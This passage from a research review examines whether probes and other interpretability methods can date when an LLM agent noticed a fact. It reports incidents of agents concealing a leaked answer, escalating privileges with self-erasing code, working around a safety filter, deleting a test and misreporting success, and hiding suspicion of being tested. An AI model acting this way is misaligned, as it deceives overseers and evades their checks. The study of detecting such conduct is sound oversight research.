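The logit lens, which translates an activation into likely words, gives a better idea of what the activations represent. At the point where the agent fills in the element, the later layers favoured words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" when the agent was about to make a mistake. The researchers suggest that the model had settled on a general strategy without adapting it to the page. This resembles an intention to search, but the activations have to contain the word at this point anyway, because the agent is about to write it.

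The earlier probe result supports only the claim that a probe can forecast mistakes. If a task calls for a search and the page has no search box, a mistake is likely whatever the agent has planned, and a probe could learn to recognise such combinations. The researchers did not train a probe for the absence of a search box, so we do not know whether the agent missed this fact or represented it and chose the action anyway.

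### Settling on a path

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, asked when an agent settles into a course of action. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to search for documents. At each step, they measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of runs' activations. They call high similarity "representational commitment". They measured how stable the behaviour was by how much the number of steps varied across runs.

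At step 4, questions with more similar activations had less variable runs, with a correlation of −0.35. The relationship was absent at steps 1 and 2, appeared at step 3, and weakened at step 5. The researchers found this step 4 peak by searching five steps and eleven layers, and it remained statistically significant after they corrected for the search. They found the same pattern in two other models. On a second set of questions, with shorter runs, the correlation peaked at step 3 with a value of −0.83.

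The retrieved text explains much of this. Runs that retrieve similar documents will have similar activations, as will ten copies of the payments agent that have read the same register entry. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted stable behaviour better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63. When Mehta and Datta controlled for text similarity, the activations were no longer significantly related to behaviour.

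A further experiment showed that similar activations do not guarantee stable behaviour. The researchers gave all runs of a question the same first three steps, then added either an instruction to commit to a strategy, a neutral text of the same length, or nothing:

| Text added | Similarity at step 4 | Variation in run length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 |
| Neutral text | 0.979 | 0.132 |
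| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 |

The neutral text made the activations more alike but did not make the runs more stable. The instruction to commit reduced variation by 28% compared with the neutral text. Variation was also lower with the instruction than with no added text, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction. The instruction did not improve accuracy.

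Settling also does not mean that the agent is right. Average similarity was 0.903 on questions that the agent mostly answered correctly and 0.932 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, but the difference was not significant. Linear probes for whether an individual run was correct had AUCs between 0.34 and 0.56. A researcher would need evidence that the agent settled before it had gathered or used information that would have changed its course to call the commitment premature. Mehta and Datta note that they did not observe this.

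The method also cannot date commitment in a single run, because it compares several runs at the same step. It may help to decide where more checking is worthwhile, since a classifier given only three partial runs per question predicted, with an average AUROC of 0.81, whether behaviour would be stable or variable.

### Detecting an instruction to collude

Probes do not always give strong results, even when the relevant information is certainly in the context. In one small experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played a committee member. The researchers used 200 prompts from an existing dataset. Half told the model to behave honestly, and half told it to collude. Each pair of prompts shared a scenario and response format and differed only in the role instructions.

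Linear probes at the final token distinguished the two conditions with AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.66, depending on the layer. When the researchers held out whole scenarios for testing, the average AUROCs were 0.55 to 0.63. These averages are uncertain because each held-out scenario had only four prompts, but they give little support for a general signal of collusion.

A classifier that used only the words of the instructions clearly separated the colluding and honest conditions, because only the colluding instructions named the option that the agent should promote. Yet the probes could barely detect this information at the final token. The model may have kept it at earlier tokens, where attention could retrieve it later, or 200 examples may have been too few to train a good probe.

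The labels also record the model's instructions, not its behaviour. Some agents instructed to collude may have behaved like honest ones. Even a perfect probe would have shown only that the activations reveal which instruction the model received. Activations were read at a single position, so the experiment could not have dated a decision to collude.

### How few of the dates concern a fact

The studies use similar language about what an agent represents or anticipates, but their labels describe different things:

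| Study | What the labels describe | What a date would refer to |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Whether the agent later reports a problem or hides it | A forecast of the outcome |
| Silva and colleagues, current program | Whether the program passes its tests now | A fact about the program |
| Silva and colleagues, later program | Whether it will pass them *k* steps later | A forecast, partly confounded with the present fact |
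| *Goal-Drift Probes* | Whether the run is about to fail | A forecast of the outcome |
| Mehta and Datta | How much repeated runs vary | The stability of a group of runs |
| *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* | Whether the next action is available on the page | A forecast of one action, possibly an intention |
| Collusion experiment | Which instruction the prompt contained | A fact in the prompt, read at one position |

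Researchers often use outcomes as labels, partly because a program can check whether a task succeeded, whereas somebody has to decide which fact mattered in each run and find the token where it entered the context. Forecasts of failure are also more directly useful to a company that wants to stop failing runs. But the predicted chance of failure can rise before the agent learns the fact, and it can stay low afterwards if the agent usually handles the fact well.

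Several of these experiments show that facts are readable. In the goal-drift experiment, researchers could identify the agent's task. In another experiment, with an agent in a grid world, a two-layer probe recovered the grid's contents with about 70% accuracy, compared with about 39% for a linear probe. But showing that a fact is readable at some point does not establish when it became readable.

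Silva and colleagues' data come closest to allowing such a date, because their labels change at a known step, when an edit makes the program correct. Suppose an agent fixes a program in step 20 and runs its tests in step 23. If a probe's score jumps as soon as the agent has written the edit, the model may have recognised that the edit works. If the score jumps only after the test results arrive, the model probably learned this from the results.

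Pooling all readings into one AUC hides this difference. A researcher would instead have to align the runs at the edit and compare them with runs of the same task in which an edit at a similar step failed. The agents made 79,480 edits, so there may be enough suitable cases. But the benchmark's tests can differ from those the agent runs, so the model might represent its edit as correct when it fails the benchmark's tests. The date would be most convincing in runs where both sets of tests give the same result.

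## Can the moment be found for one fact in one run?

A group of runs can show a clear average pattern even when no single run shows clearly when the agent noticed the fact. But an investigator usually has only one run and wants to know when the agent noticed a particular fact in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes several incidents in which researchers looked for such moments.

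### The leaked answer

In a coding session inside Anthropic, an earlier version of the model was instructed to estimate a number without reading certain database records that contained the answer. While debugging an unrelated problem, it wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked value without disclosing the leak, and it widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion.

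The investigators read the activations with sparse autoencoder features, taken from one layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and with a verbal reader that describes the activation at a single token. The features followed this order:

| Moment in the run | Active features | What the text showed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the query | None of concern | It was debugging another problem |
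| The answer appears | Cheating, having privileged information | The search results contained the answer |
| The agent remarks that it now has the data | "Point of no return" | It had noticed the answer |
| It argues that the access was unintentional | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" | It was defending itself |
| It widens the interval | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation | It wanted the interval "tight but not implausibly tight" |

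The answer entered the context with the search results, so the entry date is exact. The features show nothing suspicious before that point and signs of cheating after it. Anthropic does not give the token at which each feature first crossed a threshold, so the account establishes the order of events but not how many tokens or steps the internal representation preceded the behaviour by.

Much of the sequence was also in the agent's written reasoning, so a reader could have caught both the leak and the concealment at about the time the features became active. The features add more when the agent called its access unintentional. Anthropic takes the theft and "just following orders" features to mean that the agent regarded this explanation as a somewhat dishonest excuse. Yet Anthropic also concludes that the access really was an accident, because concerning features were absent at the query.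 The features may therefore respond to the language of excuses, whether or not the excuse is true.

In a different episode, features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" became active while the model worked around a restriction on its tools. Since features for deliberate circumvention exist and sometimes activate, their inactivity at the query is more informative. To say how much more, the investigators would need to know how often these features stay inactive when an agent searches forbidden records on purpose.

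It is less certain when the agent acted on the leak. Anthropic's summary of incidents gives a different account of what appears to be the same case. In that account, the agent sees the answer, then tries to solve the problem independently and reasons that its submission must not be too accurate. If that account is right, the leak may have influenced the final number only indirectly, and the first act that depended on it could be hard to identify.

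A second cover-up shows better what internal readings can add. An agent needed to edit files it had no permission to edit, and found a way to run code with greater privileges by inserting it into a configuration file. It called the plan "sneaky", and features for backdoors and malware were active while it was writing. The code removed itself after running, and the agent's comment in the code gave the innocent reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean. While the agent ran the cleanup commands, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbal reader's output included "cleanup to avoid detection". The comment and the readings point to different motives, but code that erases its own traces resembles malware whatever its author intends, so the readings may reflect the code itself.

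### When two readers disagree

In another session, a safety filter stopped an agent from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The agent acknowledged that the filter was right, then planned to leave the flag out and let the user add it when starting the script. A "policy violation" feature was active when the agent first tried to write the flag, before the filter blocked the attempt. Features for evasion and secrecy were active as the agent wrote the workaround. But the verbal descriptions from the moment of the block presented the workaround as legitimate.

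Anthropic reconciles the two by suggesting that the model represented the act of getting around a check without representing it as wrong. A researcher who used the feature to date the agent's recognition of wrongdoing would put it before the block, while one who relied on the descriptions might find no date.

Verbal descriptions can also indicate something that sparse autoencoder features do not. During training, an agent had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. At about 10% of tokens, the verbal descriptions referred to somebody grading the work, although the agent never wrote about grading. The sparse autoencoder features indicated that the agent knew it was breaking the rules, but they did not indicate a grader. Anthropic trusts the descriptions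 because there were so many of them, and suspects that its autoencoder had not learned the relevant feature. But the agent's instructions had mentioned a reward for passing the tests, so a verbal reader that recovered those instructions could have inferred a grader by itself.

### Measuring unspoken suspicion

Anthropic measured how often a model suspected it was being tested, across many conversations. In its automated audits, simulated users put the model in situations that might provoke misconduct. The researchers removed transcripts whose scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation or monitoring, then took descriptions at the punctuation mark that opens each of the model's turns. They found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in some form in 7.6%. In most of the turns that showed awareness, the model did not mention it.

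For comparison, Anthropic examined 465 transcripts from internal coding work, with about 2,700 turns. In seven turns, or roughly 0.3%, descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test, though it never mentioned one. Even if all seven were in different transcripts, only 1.5% of transcripts would be given an onset date for a test that was not taking place. This is a low rate of false onsets, but routine coding differs from an audit about shutdown or blackmail, and Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in real conversations with higher stakes. Some of the seven readings may also be correct, since a model can suspect a test when there is none.

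The researchers built a second reader from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without calling it a test, taking the difference between the average activations of the two sets. This probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbal descriptions. Both readers clearly flagged some of the same transcripts, and Anthropic presents four of these as more trustworthy. In one, a credit union customer hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model's reasoning treated the customer as a person in distress, while the verbal descriptions described the exchange as a safety test.

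Agreement in selected cases is weaker evidence than it looks. The four examples were among the 5% with the strongest probe readings. If the probe's readings were unrelated to the descriptions, about 5% of the turns that the descriptions flagged would still fall in the probe's top 5%, so 1,000 flagged turns would give about 50 matches to choose from. Agreement between two methods supports a shared date only if it occurs more often than chance, under a rule that the researcher fixed before looking at the results.

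When one reader gives step 5 and another gives step 8, the researcher should report both dates, along with what each reader detected and how often it fires in runs without the fact. Averaging the dates to 6.5 makes no sense, because the readers may have detected different contents. A single reader's date is the step at which that reader responded, and the audit figures give little reason to expect another reader to respond at the same step.

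### Signals before a destructive action

Anthropic also looked for warning signs in the turns before an agent did something hard to reverse, such as changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. The researchers cut real transcripts just before the destructive act and let the model continue. They then steered the model with directions for emotions and personality traits, which they had obtained by comparing activations across stories or across models given different instructions.

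Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or careful traits such as "perfectionist" did the opposite. Unsteered transcripts showed the same pattern: on average, activations for positive emotions were stronger, and those for negative emotions and carefulness weaker, in turns just before a destructive action than in turns just before the model stopped to think.

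This gives a warning but does not date when the agent came to represent any particular fact. The differences are averages over many scenarios, so they do not show how clearly a single run would stand out. They also concern a tendency to act without deliberating, which an agent could have whether or not it had noticed that the database was live.

A more specific signal appeared in a session where an agent lacked the credentials to sign code. After the user insisted that the agent had signed code before, it began to search the memory of running programs for credentials. A feature for security risks and data leaks first fired when the agent inspected those programs, and it grew stronger during the memory scan. The decoding date therefore coincides with the start of the questionable conduct rather than preceding it.

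Steering a related feature, for unsafe code, reduced the search whether the feature was turned down or moderately up. With it turned down, the agent pursued the task by ordinary means, and with it turned up, the agent refused more often. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and a negative judgement of it. If so, an investigator who found the feature active at some step could not tell from that alone whether the agent was moving towards the act or away from it.

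### What a case study can support

To monitor training, Anthropic recorded each chosen feature's highest activation in a transcript and flagged transcripts in the top 1% relative to a reference set. An automated process removed groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and researchers then reviewed the most concerning groups. Every case found this way has an active feature, so these cases cannot show how often the same behaviour occurs when the feature is inactive. Monitoring many features also produces more false alarms by chance, as does monitoring many steps.

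The two cover-ups seem to have drawn attention because of what the agents did, which avoids that circularity. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and none from the final version of the model. But the researchers already knew what had happened when they interpreted the features, and they do not report how many features they considered for each transcript. Choosing features after seeing the run makes chance matches likely. A fairer test would apply the features from the database incident, with fixed thresholds, to the next leak.

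Anthropic reports no intervention on the features in either cover-up, and it says it did not test for a causal effect in the cases of unspoken grading awareness. It did test whether the suspicion of being evaluated had a causal effect at the level of groups. Suppressing three related directions led to moderately more misconduct in the audits, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse, while suppressing unrelated directions had smaller or no significant effects. The suppression applied to every token, so the test cannot show when in a conversation the suspicion mattered.

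For the database incident, matched runs could separate the contents that the case study leaves mixed together:

| Changed piece of information | What a difference in the readings would show |
|---|---|
| The search returns an unrelated number instead of the answer | The readings depend on the answer having arrived |
| The instructions permit reading the records | The readings depend on the access being forbidden |
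| The instructions say that nobody will check the interval | The readings depend on the risk of discovery |

Each comparison would keep the rest of the recorded text the same. If the "cheating" feature fired just as strongly when the agent had permission, it would be a poor guide to when the agent recognised a violation, though it might still indicate that the answer had arrived. The second comparison changes text near the start of the run, so the two runs could already differ before the query, and the researcher would look for the step at which the difference grows.

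Features can differ by chance in a single matched pair. Repeating the comparison with different numbers, databases and wordings would show whether the same features respond each time. It would also give a false-onset rate and a miss rate for this kind of leak, which the original transcript alone cannot provide.

### A login page with known states

In an artificial setting, researchers can know exactly when the relevant fact becomes true. One small experiment simulated a login page. Users could always read but could write only after logging in. Three failed logins locked the account permanently, and logging out reset the count of failures. A session was in one of six states: logged in, logged out with no failures, logged out with one failure, logged out with two failures, locked, or "rule broken", which lasted for the rest of the session. The text never named the state, and the third failure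 produced the same error message as the first two.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, read about 4,000 such sessions without acting in them. A linear probe on its activations identified the current state 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that used only the text and 20% for always guessing the most common state. When the state depended on the order of events, the probe was right 80.8% of the time. No method that ignored the order could exceed 60.4%, so the activations reflected more than which events had occurred.

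The "rule broken" state was among the easiest to read, which is encouraging for dating because the state begins at a known event and never ends. However, the experiment measured accuracy at individual events and did not record when the probe first crossed its threshold, so we do not know how often it would have fired before the violation or how long after it.

The probe failed on a fact that required counting. On the cases where order mattered, it distinguished "two failures" from "locked" only 50.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Stating the rules at the start of the session raised this only to 56%. The errors depended on how much uneventful text followed the last failed attempt:

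| True state | Right after the last failure | After 2–4 uneventful turns | After 5–8 uneventful turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two failures | 82% correct | 34% | 10% |

For "locked", accuracy instead rose from 59% right after the last failure to as much as 96% after many uneventful turns. When the probe was wrong on "two failures", it usually output "locked". A researcher who dated the lock by the first "locked" reading would therefore often record a lock that never happened, placing it several turns after the second failure. For accounts that were locked, the date would often be late. The probe may have learned to treat uneventful turns as a sign of a lock, if long uneventful stretches in the training sessions more often followed one.

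To test whether the model held a wrong count or no count at all, the experimenters trained two more probes on separate halves of the sessions. If the model represented a definite but mistaken state, both probes should usually report the same mistake. Where the original probe had been wrong about "two failures" and "locked", the two new probes agreed only 34% of the time, which suggests that they were guessing. The original probe had been 79% to 93% confident in these errors, so a high confidence score does not rule out a false onset.

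If probes trained on different halves of the data disagree, that does not prove the count was absent, because each probe had less data and could have missed a weak signal. The check still takes little effort, and an investigator can apply it to an incident. If the probes give dates several steps apart for the same fact, the investigator should not rely on either date.

### A model that marks suspected tests

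A login page establishes the true state of the account, but not how the model represents it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model whose output supplies a label for what it represents. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on roughly 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to keep adding the symbol without mentioning it or tests in its reasoning.

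How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the model was told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the model was told in the system prompt that it was being evaluated. When the model was told that it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset with a reported rate.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations at 11 positions, from the first token of the user's message to 16 tokens into the answer. They used ten linear probes, 22 measures based on the J-lens, and an activation oracle. All of them came from the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. The most informative position was just before the reasoning began. The best version of each reader had these AUCs there:

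| Dataset | Linear probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real conversations | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench, harmful requests with test cues | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers, requests that hint at a test | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No probe was reliable across the datasets. These are also the best results from many attempts, and unrelated directions could do nearly as well or better. Among 12 neutral directions, the 95th percentile of AUC at this position was 0.692, above the best probe's median. Even the highest AUC for real conversations, 0.821, would be enough to date only a few individual cases. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that 1% of unmarked answers exceed would detect only about 15% of marked ones at that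 AUC.

In the BBH results, a first-crossing rule could have dated the model's suspicion to a word that came before the question. The prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. At the first token of the user's message, the same linear probe scored 0.979, while one of the J-lens measures scored 0.022, which is almost perfect separation in the wrong direction.

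The probe's median AUC fell from 0.609 after the reasoning began and stayed between 0.49 and 0.58 until the reasoning ended. The model still produced the symbol later, so it may have retrieved the relevant cues from earlier tokens or judged the prompt only when writing its answer. The symbol shows whether the model had classified the prompt as a test by the time it answered, so it sets only an upper limit on when the model first did so.

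The label is also imperfect. The symbol tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test-like, but slightly less often on those where it had suspected the user of testing it. It was especially unreliable with agents. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks with tools, it appeared in only 6.3% of runs even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. Some of the readers' apparent errors may therefore be cases where the model suspected a test but left the symbol out. The additional training may also have changed how the model represents tests, in which case readers built on the original model would no longer match that representation.

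Adding one direction at several layers raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the opposite way lowered its rate on BBH from 63.2% to 37.9%. But when the same direction was used as a probe just before the reasoning, it predicted the symbol no better than chance, with a median AUC of 0.485. Successful steering therefore does not show that a direction can be used to date when the content appears on its own.

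### What the logs establish

An investigator without access to the activations can still date when information reached an agent. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the files that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, left on a computer. They installed it on a virtual machine, had it perform a series of actions, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action.

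OpenClaw stores each session as a sequence of records. Each tool call has a unique identifier, and the record of its result contains that identifier, the output and a timestamp. If the payments agent ran on OpenClaw, an investigator could find out when the register returned "status: barred" and which actions followed. The transcript may also contain the agent's reasoning, but some model providers supply it only in summarized or encrypted form.

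The agent may have received the fact before the register replied. OpenClaw adds a memory file to the system prompt and instructs the agent to read its notes from the two most recent days. If yesterday's notes mentioned the bar, the fact could have entered the context before step 4. The investigator can recover earlier versions of these files from the agent's reads and edits, but edits the user made directly do not appear in the transcript. A list of the files added to the prompt may be missing or cover only the latest state.

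Gruber and Hilgert point out that the software does not save the full context the model received at each call. This also limits later work with probes, because recomputing the activations requires the complete text. Running the agent again does not solve this, because it may behave differently. In their tests, the agent sometimes responded to the same reminder request by creating a scheduled task and sometimes by changing a file of periodic duties.

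In long sessions, OpenClaw replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary and records where it did so. Suppose this happened between steps 4 and 9 of the payments run. The log would still contain the register's reply, but the investigator would have to check whether the summary mentioned the bar. If neither the summary nor any other text in the context mentioned it, the agent no longer had the fact available when it paid.

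## Why might an agent represent a fact and not use it?

Suppose a probe that passes the usual controls detects the step 6 bar on paying the supplier in the payments run, and the agent still pays the supplier in step 9. Perhaps the agent did not retrieve the fact when it chose, did not connect it with the rule, or gave more weight to something else. Decoding alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so a researcher has to change something in the run and see whether the agent's choice changes.

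### A test for each grade of knowledge

| Grade | Test in the payments run | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Represented | A probe separates the run from a matched run with an active supplier | Whether the model can report or use the fact |
| Accessible | A copy of the run, stopped in step 8, gives the right answer when asked about the supplier's status | Whether the question made the model look the status up |
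| Acted on | Changing the representation changes what the agent does in step 9 | Whether anything similar happens in ordinary runs |

The simplest test is to change the text. In a matched run, the register returns "status: active" instead of showing the supplier as barred, and the researcher compares how likely the agent is to hold the payment in step 9 of each run. Suppose the probability of holding is 2% with the active supplier and 27% with the barred one. An agent that always takes its most probable action pays both times, but the barred status still affected the decision, because it raised the log-odds of holding from −3.9 to −1.0. If the probability were 2% in both runs, the status in the record would have made no difference.

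This comparison shows whether the record influenced the choice, but not which activations carried the influence. To find that out, the researcher has to intervene on the activations.

### Removing a property, swapping activations and steering

One kind of intervention deletes a property and checks whether behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues called this amnesic probing in a 2021 paper. In a linear version, the researcher trains a probe for the bar and removes the part of each activation that lies along the probe's weights *w*:

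*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

The researcher then trains a new probe on what remains and repeats the process until no linear probe beats chance. If the agent held payments to barred suppliers before the removal and makes them afterwards, it had been using something that the removal destroyed. Deleting the same number of random directions shows how much of the change comes from general damage. The method can also delete correlates of the bar, such as a foreign account, and it can miss representations of the bar that are nonlinear or that sit at tokens she did not edit.

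A swap copies activations from one run into another at chosen tokens and layers. Suppose the agent normally holds barred payments. If it pays after the researcher inserts activations from the active run, its decision to hold depended on something in the replaced activations. Swapping in the other direction tests whether activations from the barred run are enough to stop a legitimate payment. The inserted activations come from a real run, so they are less artificial than a vector of arbitrary size. But a swap transfers everything that differs between the runs at that location, so the two runs should differ only in the status.

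Swapping is harder to interpret when the agent pays in both runs, because its action does not differ between them. The researcher then has to measure the probability of holding, as in the text comparison.

Steering can mislead whether or not it changes the agent's behaviour. If the agent holds the payment after being steered towards "barred", the added vector may have been far larger than the difference the bar makes to the agent's activations in an ordinary run. It may also have made the agent more cautious about every payment, or activated a pathway that the agent does not normally use. The researcher should therefore match the vector's size to the difference in activations between matched runs, compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same size, and check that payments to active suppliers still go through. Even then, a successful result shows only that the agent can respond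 to the direction. To show that it normally does, the researcher must also remove the naturally occurring signal and find that the agent's behaviour changes.

Failed steering is also inconclusive. The agent may retrieve the status from other tokens, or may have already decided at an earlier layer. Steering may also make holding more likely, but not by enough to reverse the choice.

The best direction for reading a fact from the activations can also differ from the direction in which the fact changes them. Suppose one number in the activations equals the fact plus some noise, and a second equals the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But changing the fact changes only the first number, so the fact's direction is (1, 0). Steering with the probe's weights would also change the second number, which could disrupt later computations that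 use it.

A failed intervention is informative when the researcher has a positive control. She could first find runs in which the agent holds payments because of the bar, and show that the same edit makes it pay. If the edit works in those runs but has no effect in the run being studied, the agent probably was not using that representation there.

### Comparing a probe with the model's own answers

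Before explaining why a model does not use a fact, a researcher has to establish that a gap exists, which requires measuring the probe and the model's output in the same way. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this for facts that models had learned in training, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question they collected correct and incorrect answers, then measured how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one:

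*K* = (number of correct–incorrect pairs ranked in the right order) / (number of such pairs)

They applied this measure to a linear probe on the activations and to three scores based on the model's output probabilities. Two of the scores measured how likely the model was to generate the answer, one with an adjustment for length and one without. The third measured how likely the model was to call the answer true when asked.

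One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with a similar name, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, so *K* was 8/8. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them gave 3/8, and ranking them by its judgement of whether each was true gave 5/8.

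Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output score's. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The probe had an advantage because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the output scores involved no training. Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training data and, where both sides of a fact were people, as with marriages, kept any name from appearing in both sets. The probe therefore could not simply have memorised the answers. It might have learned to recognise typical answers, since its correct examples were the model's own most likely answers and its wrong ones came from more random sampling. But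 favouring typical answers would have lowered its score for answers the model never generates, so this does not easily explain the 9%.

Asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than either measure of how likely the model was to generate that answer. A fact can thus be accessible through one question but not another. For the payments agent, "Is this supplier barred?" is an easier test than "Is there any reason not to pay?", but only the open question resembles what the agent has to work out itself.

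### Hazards that a model does not flag

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap in *Interpretability without actionability*. In March 2026 they gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model had to assess each case and recommend an action, and it flagged 45.1% of the hazards. A linear probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45.1% from the 98.2% and describe the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

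The 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model flagged while also flagging 15.6% of the harmless cases. The AUROC measures the probe's performance across all false-alarm rates, and random guessing would score 50%. For a fairer comparison, the probe's threshold could be set so that it also flags 15.6% of harmless cases. It would then catch about 97% of hazards, if its scores in the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. The difference in metrics therefore does not explain the gap, but three other problems could.

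Part of the gap between what the model represented and what it did came from how the researchers graded its replies. Their software searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With an improved search, the model's score rose from 45.1% to 72.9%.

The probe may also have detected the source of each case. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, but 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer tested, averaging over all tokens, so vocabulary and style may account for much of its success. Among the physician-written cases, the model flagged 47% of hazards and 32% of harmless cases under the original grading. A probe score for these cases alone would be a more useful comparison,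 but the study does not report one.

Finally, the probe had learned from labelled cases, while the model was given only an instruction. A fair test would use hazards and harmless cases from the same source, grade the replies accurately and match the false-alarm rates. It would also include a text classifier trained on the same labels and a version of the model given the same examples.

Basu and colleagues then tried to make the model flag the hazards it had missed. They subtracted its average activation on missed hazards from its average on caught ones, and added the resulting direction during new runs. At the highest strength, the model flagged 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed but no longer flagged 4 of the 65 it had caught. At a tenth of that strength, it gained 5 and lost 5, while adding a random direction made it gain 7 and lose 7. The researchers could not complete the random control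 at the highest strength, but at half that strength, adding a random direction made the model lose more hazards than it gained.

This direction overlapped only partly with the one that separated hazards from harmless cases (cosine 0.50), so the experiment did not directly steer the model's representation of hazards. The 60 hazards that stayed uncorrected are therefore weak evidence that the model ignores that representation.

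Two further interventions show why controls matter. In Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computation through named concepts, suppressing concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26, so the 17 corrections probably reflect general disruption. In Qwen, the researchers fixed the strength of 20 sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards, which did not change whether any case was flagged. They suggest that later layers compensated. But fixing random features had no effect either, and the experiment included no edit at that layer that was known to work, so it cannot distinguish compensation from an ineffective intervention.

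### Has the probe simply learned the task?

The difference in training matters even more in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026). In this study, a model reads the transcript of a failed run by a group of agents and has to name the earliest step that caused the failure. The researchers tested seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They also trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of each step, and took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

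| Method | Correct step, short transcripts (9 steps on average) | Correct step, long transcripts (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt for each small model | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe on each small model | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting in each small model | 22–38% | 11–29% |
| Larger commercial models, prompted | 43–52% | 25–39% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the small models encode the failing step but do not report it. They tried to get the models to report it with a method they call grafting, which links two groups of attention heads, the transformer components that fetch information from earlier tokens. The first group contains up to five heads whose attention most often fell on the failing step in the training transcripts. The second contains up to five other heads that contributed most to the step number the model wrote. On a new transcript, grafting takes a vote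 among the first group to pick a step, then adds a signal for that step's number to the second group. This produced better answers than the best prompt in all fourteen combinations of model and transcript type.

However, the probe, unlike the prompted model, was trained on labelled failures. It may have learned which agent usually makes the decisive mistake, or at which step annotators tend to place it, often the last one in Naagarajan and Streif's data. Zheng and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the step number, the agent's name or the text.

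Grafting reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Choosing a few heads leaves less room to learn the task than fitting thousands of probe weights, but the choice still depends on the labels. A head that tends to attend to early steps could do well because of position alone, and the intervention would then write the winning step into the answer. A useful control would be to graft in a guess based only on position and check whether the model's score improves as much.

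The test sets were also small. The reported percentages are consistent with sets of 63 short and 28 long transcripts, so each long transcript accounts for 3.6 percentage points. For Qwen 1.5B on the long transcripts, the probe got 7 right and the best prompt got 5. The differences on short transcripts are more convincing. For Qwen 7B, the percentages correspond to 30 correct answers for the probe and 9 for the best prompt.

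Choosing the best layer could have inflated the probes' scores. The researchers trained two probes per layer (56 for Qwen 7B) and do not explain how they chose the one they report. If 56 independent probes each had a true accuracy of 30%, the best would score about 43% on 63 transcripts by chance. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the actual inflation would be smaller. Choosing the layer on separate data would avoid it.

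The researchers could test this objection by training the small models on the same labelled transcripts to name the failing step. If the trained models did as well as their probes, the original gap would mostly be due to the lack of this training. If they still did worse, it would be more plausible that the models cannot express something they represent.

### From observation to belief to action

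A fact can fail to influence an agent's choice at more than one point. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, May 2026) distinguishes between forming a belief from observations and choosing an action based on that belief. In the study's simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B. The model sees the payoffs and all past moves, and has to infer how often its opponent plays each letter. It then answers with a single letter, without writing any reasoning.

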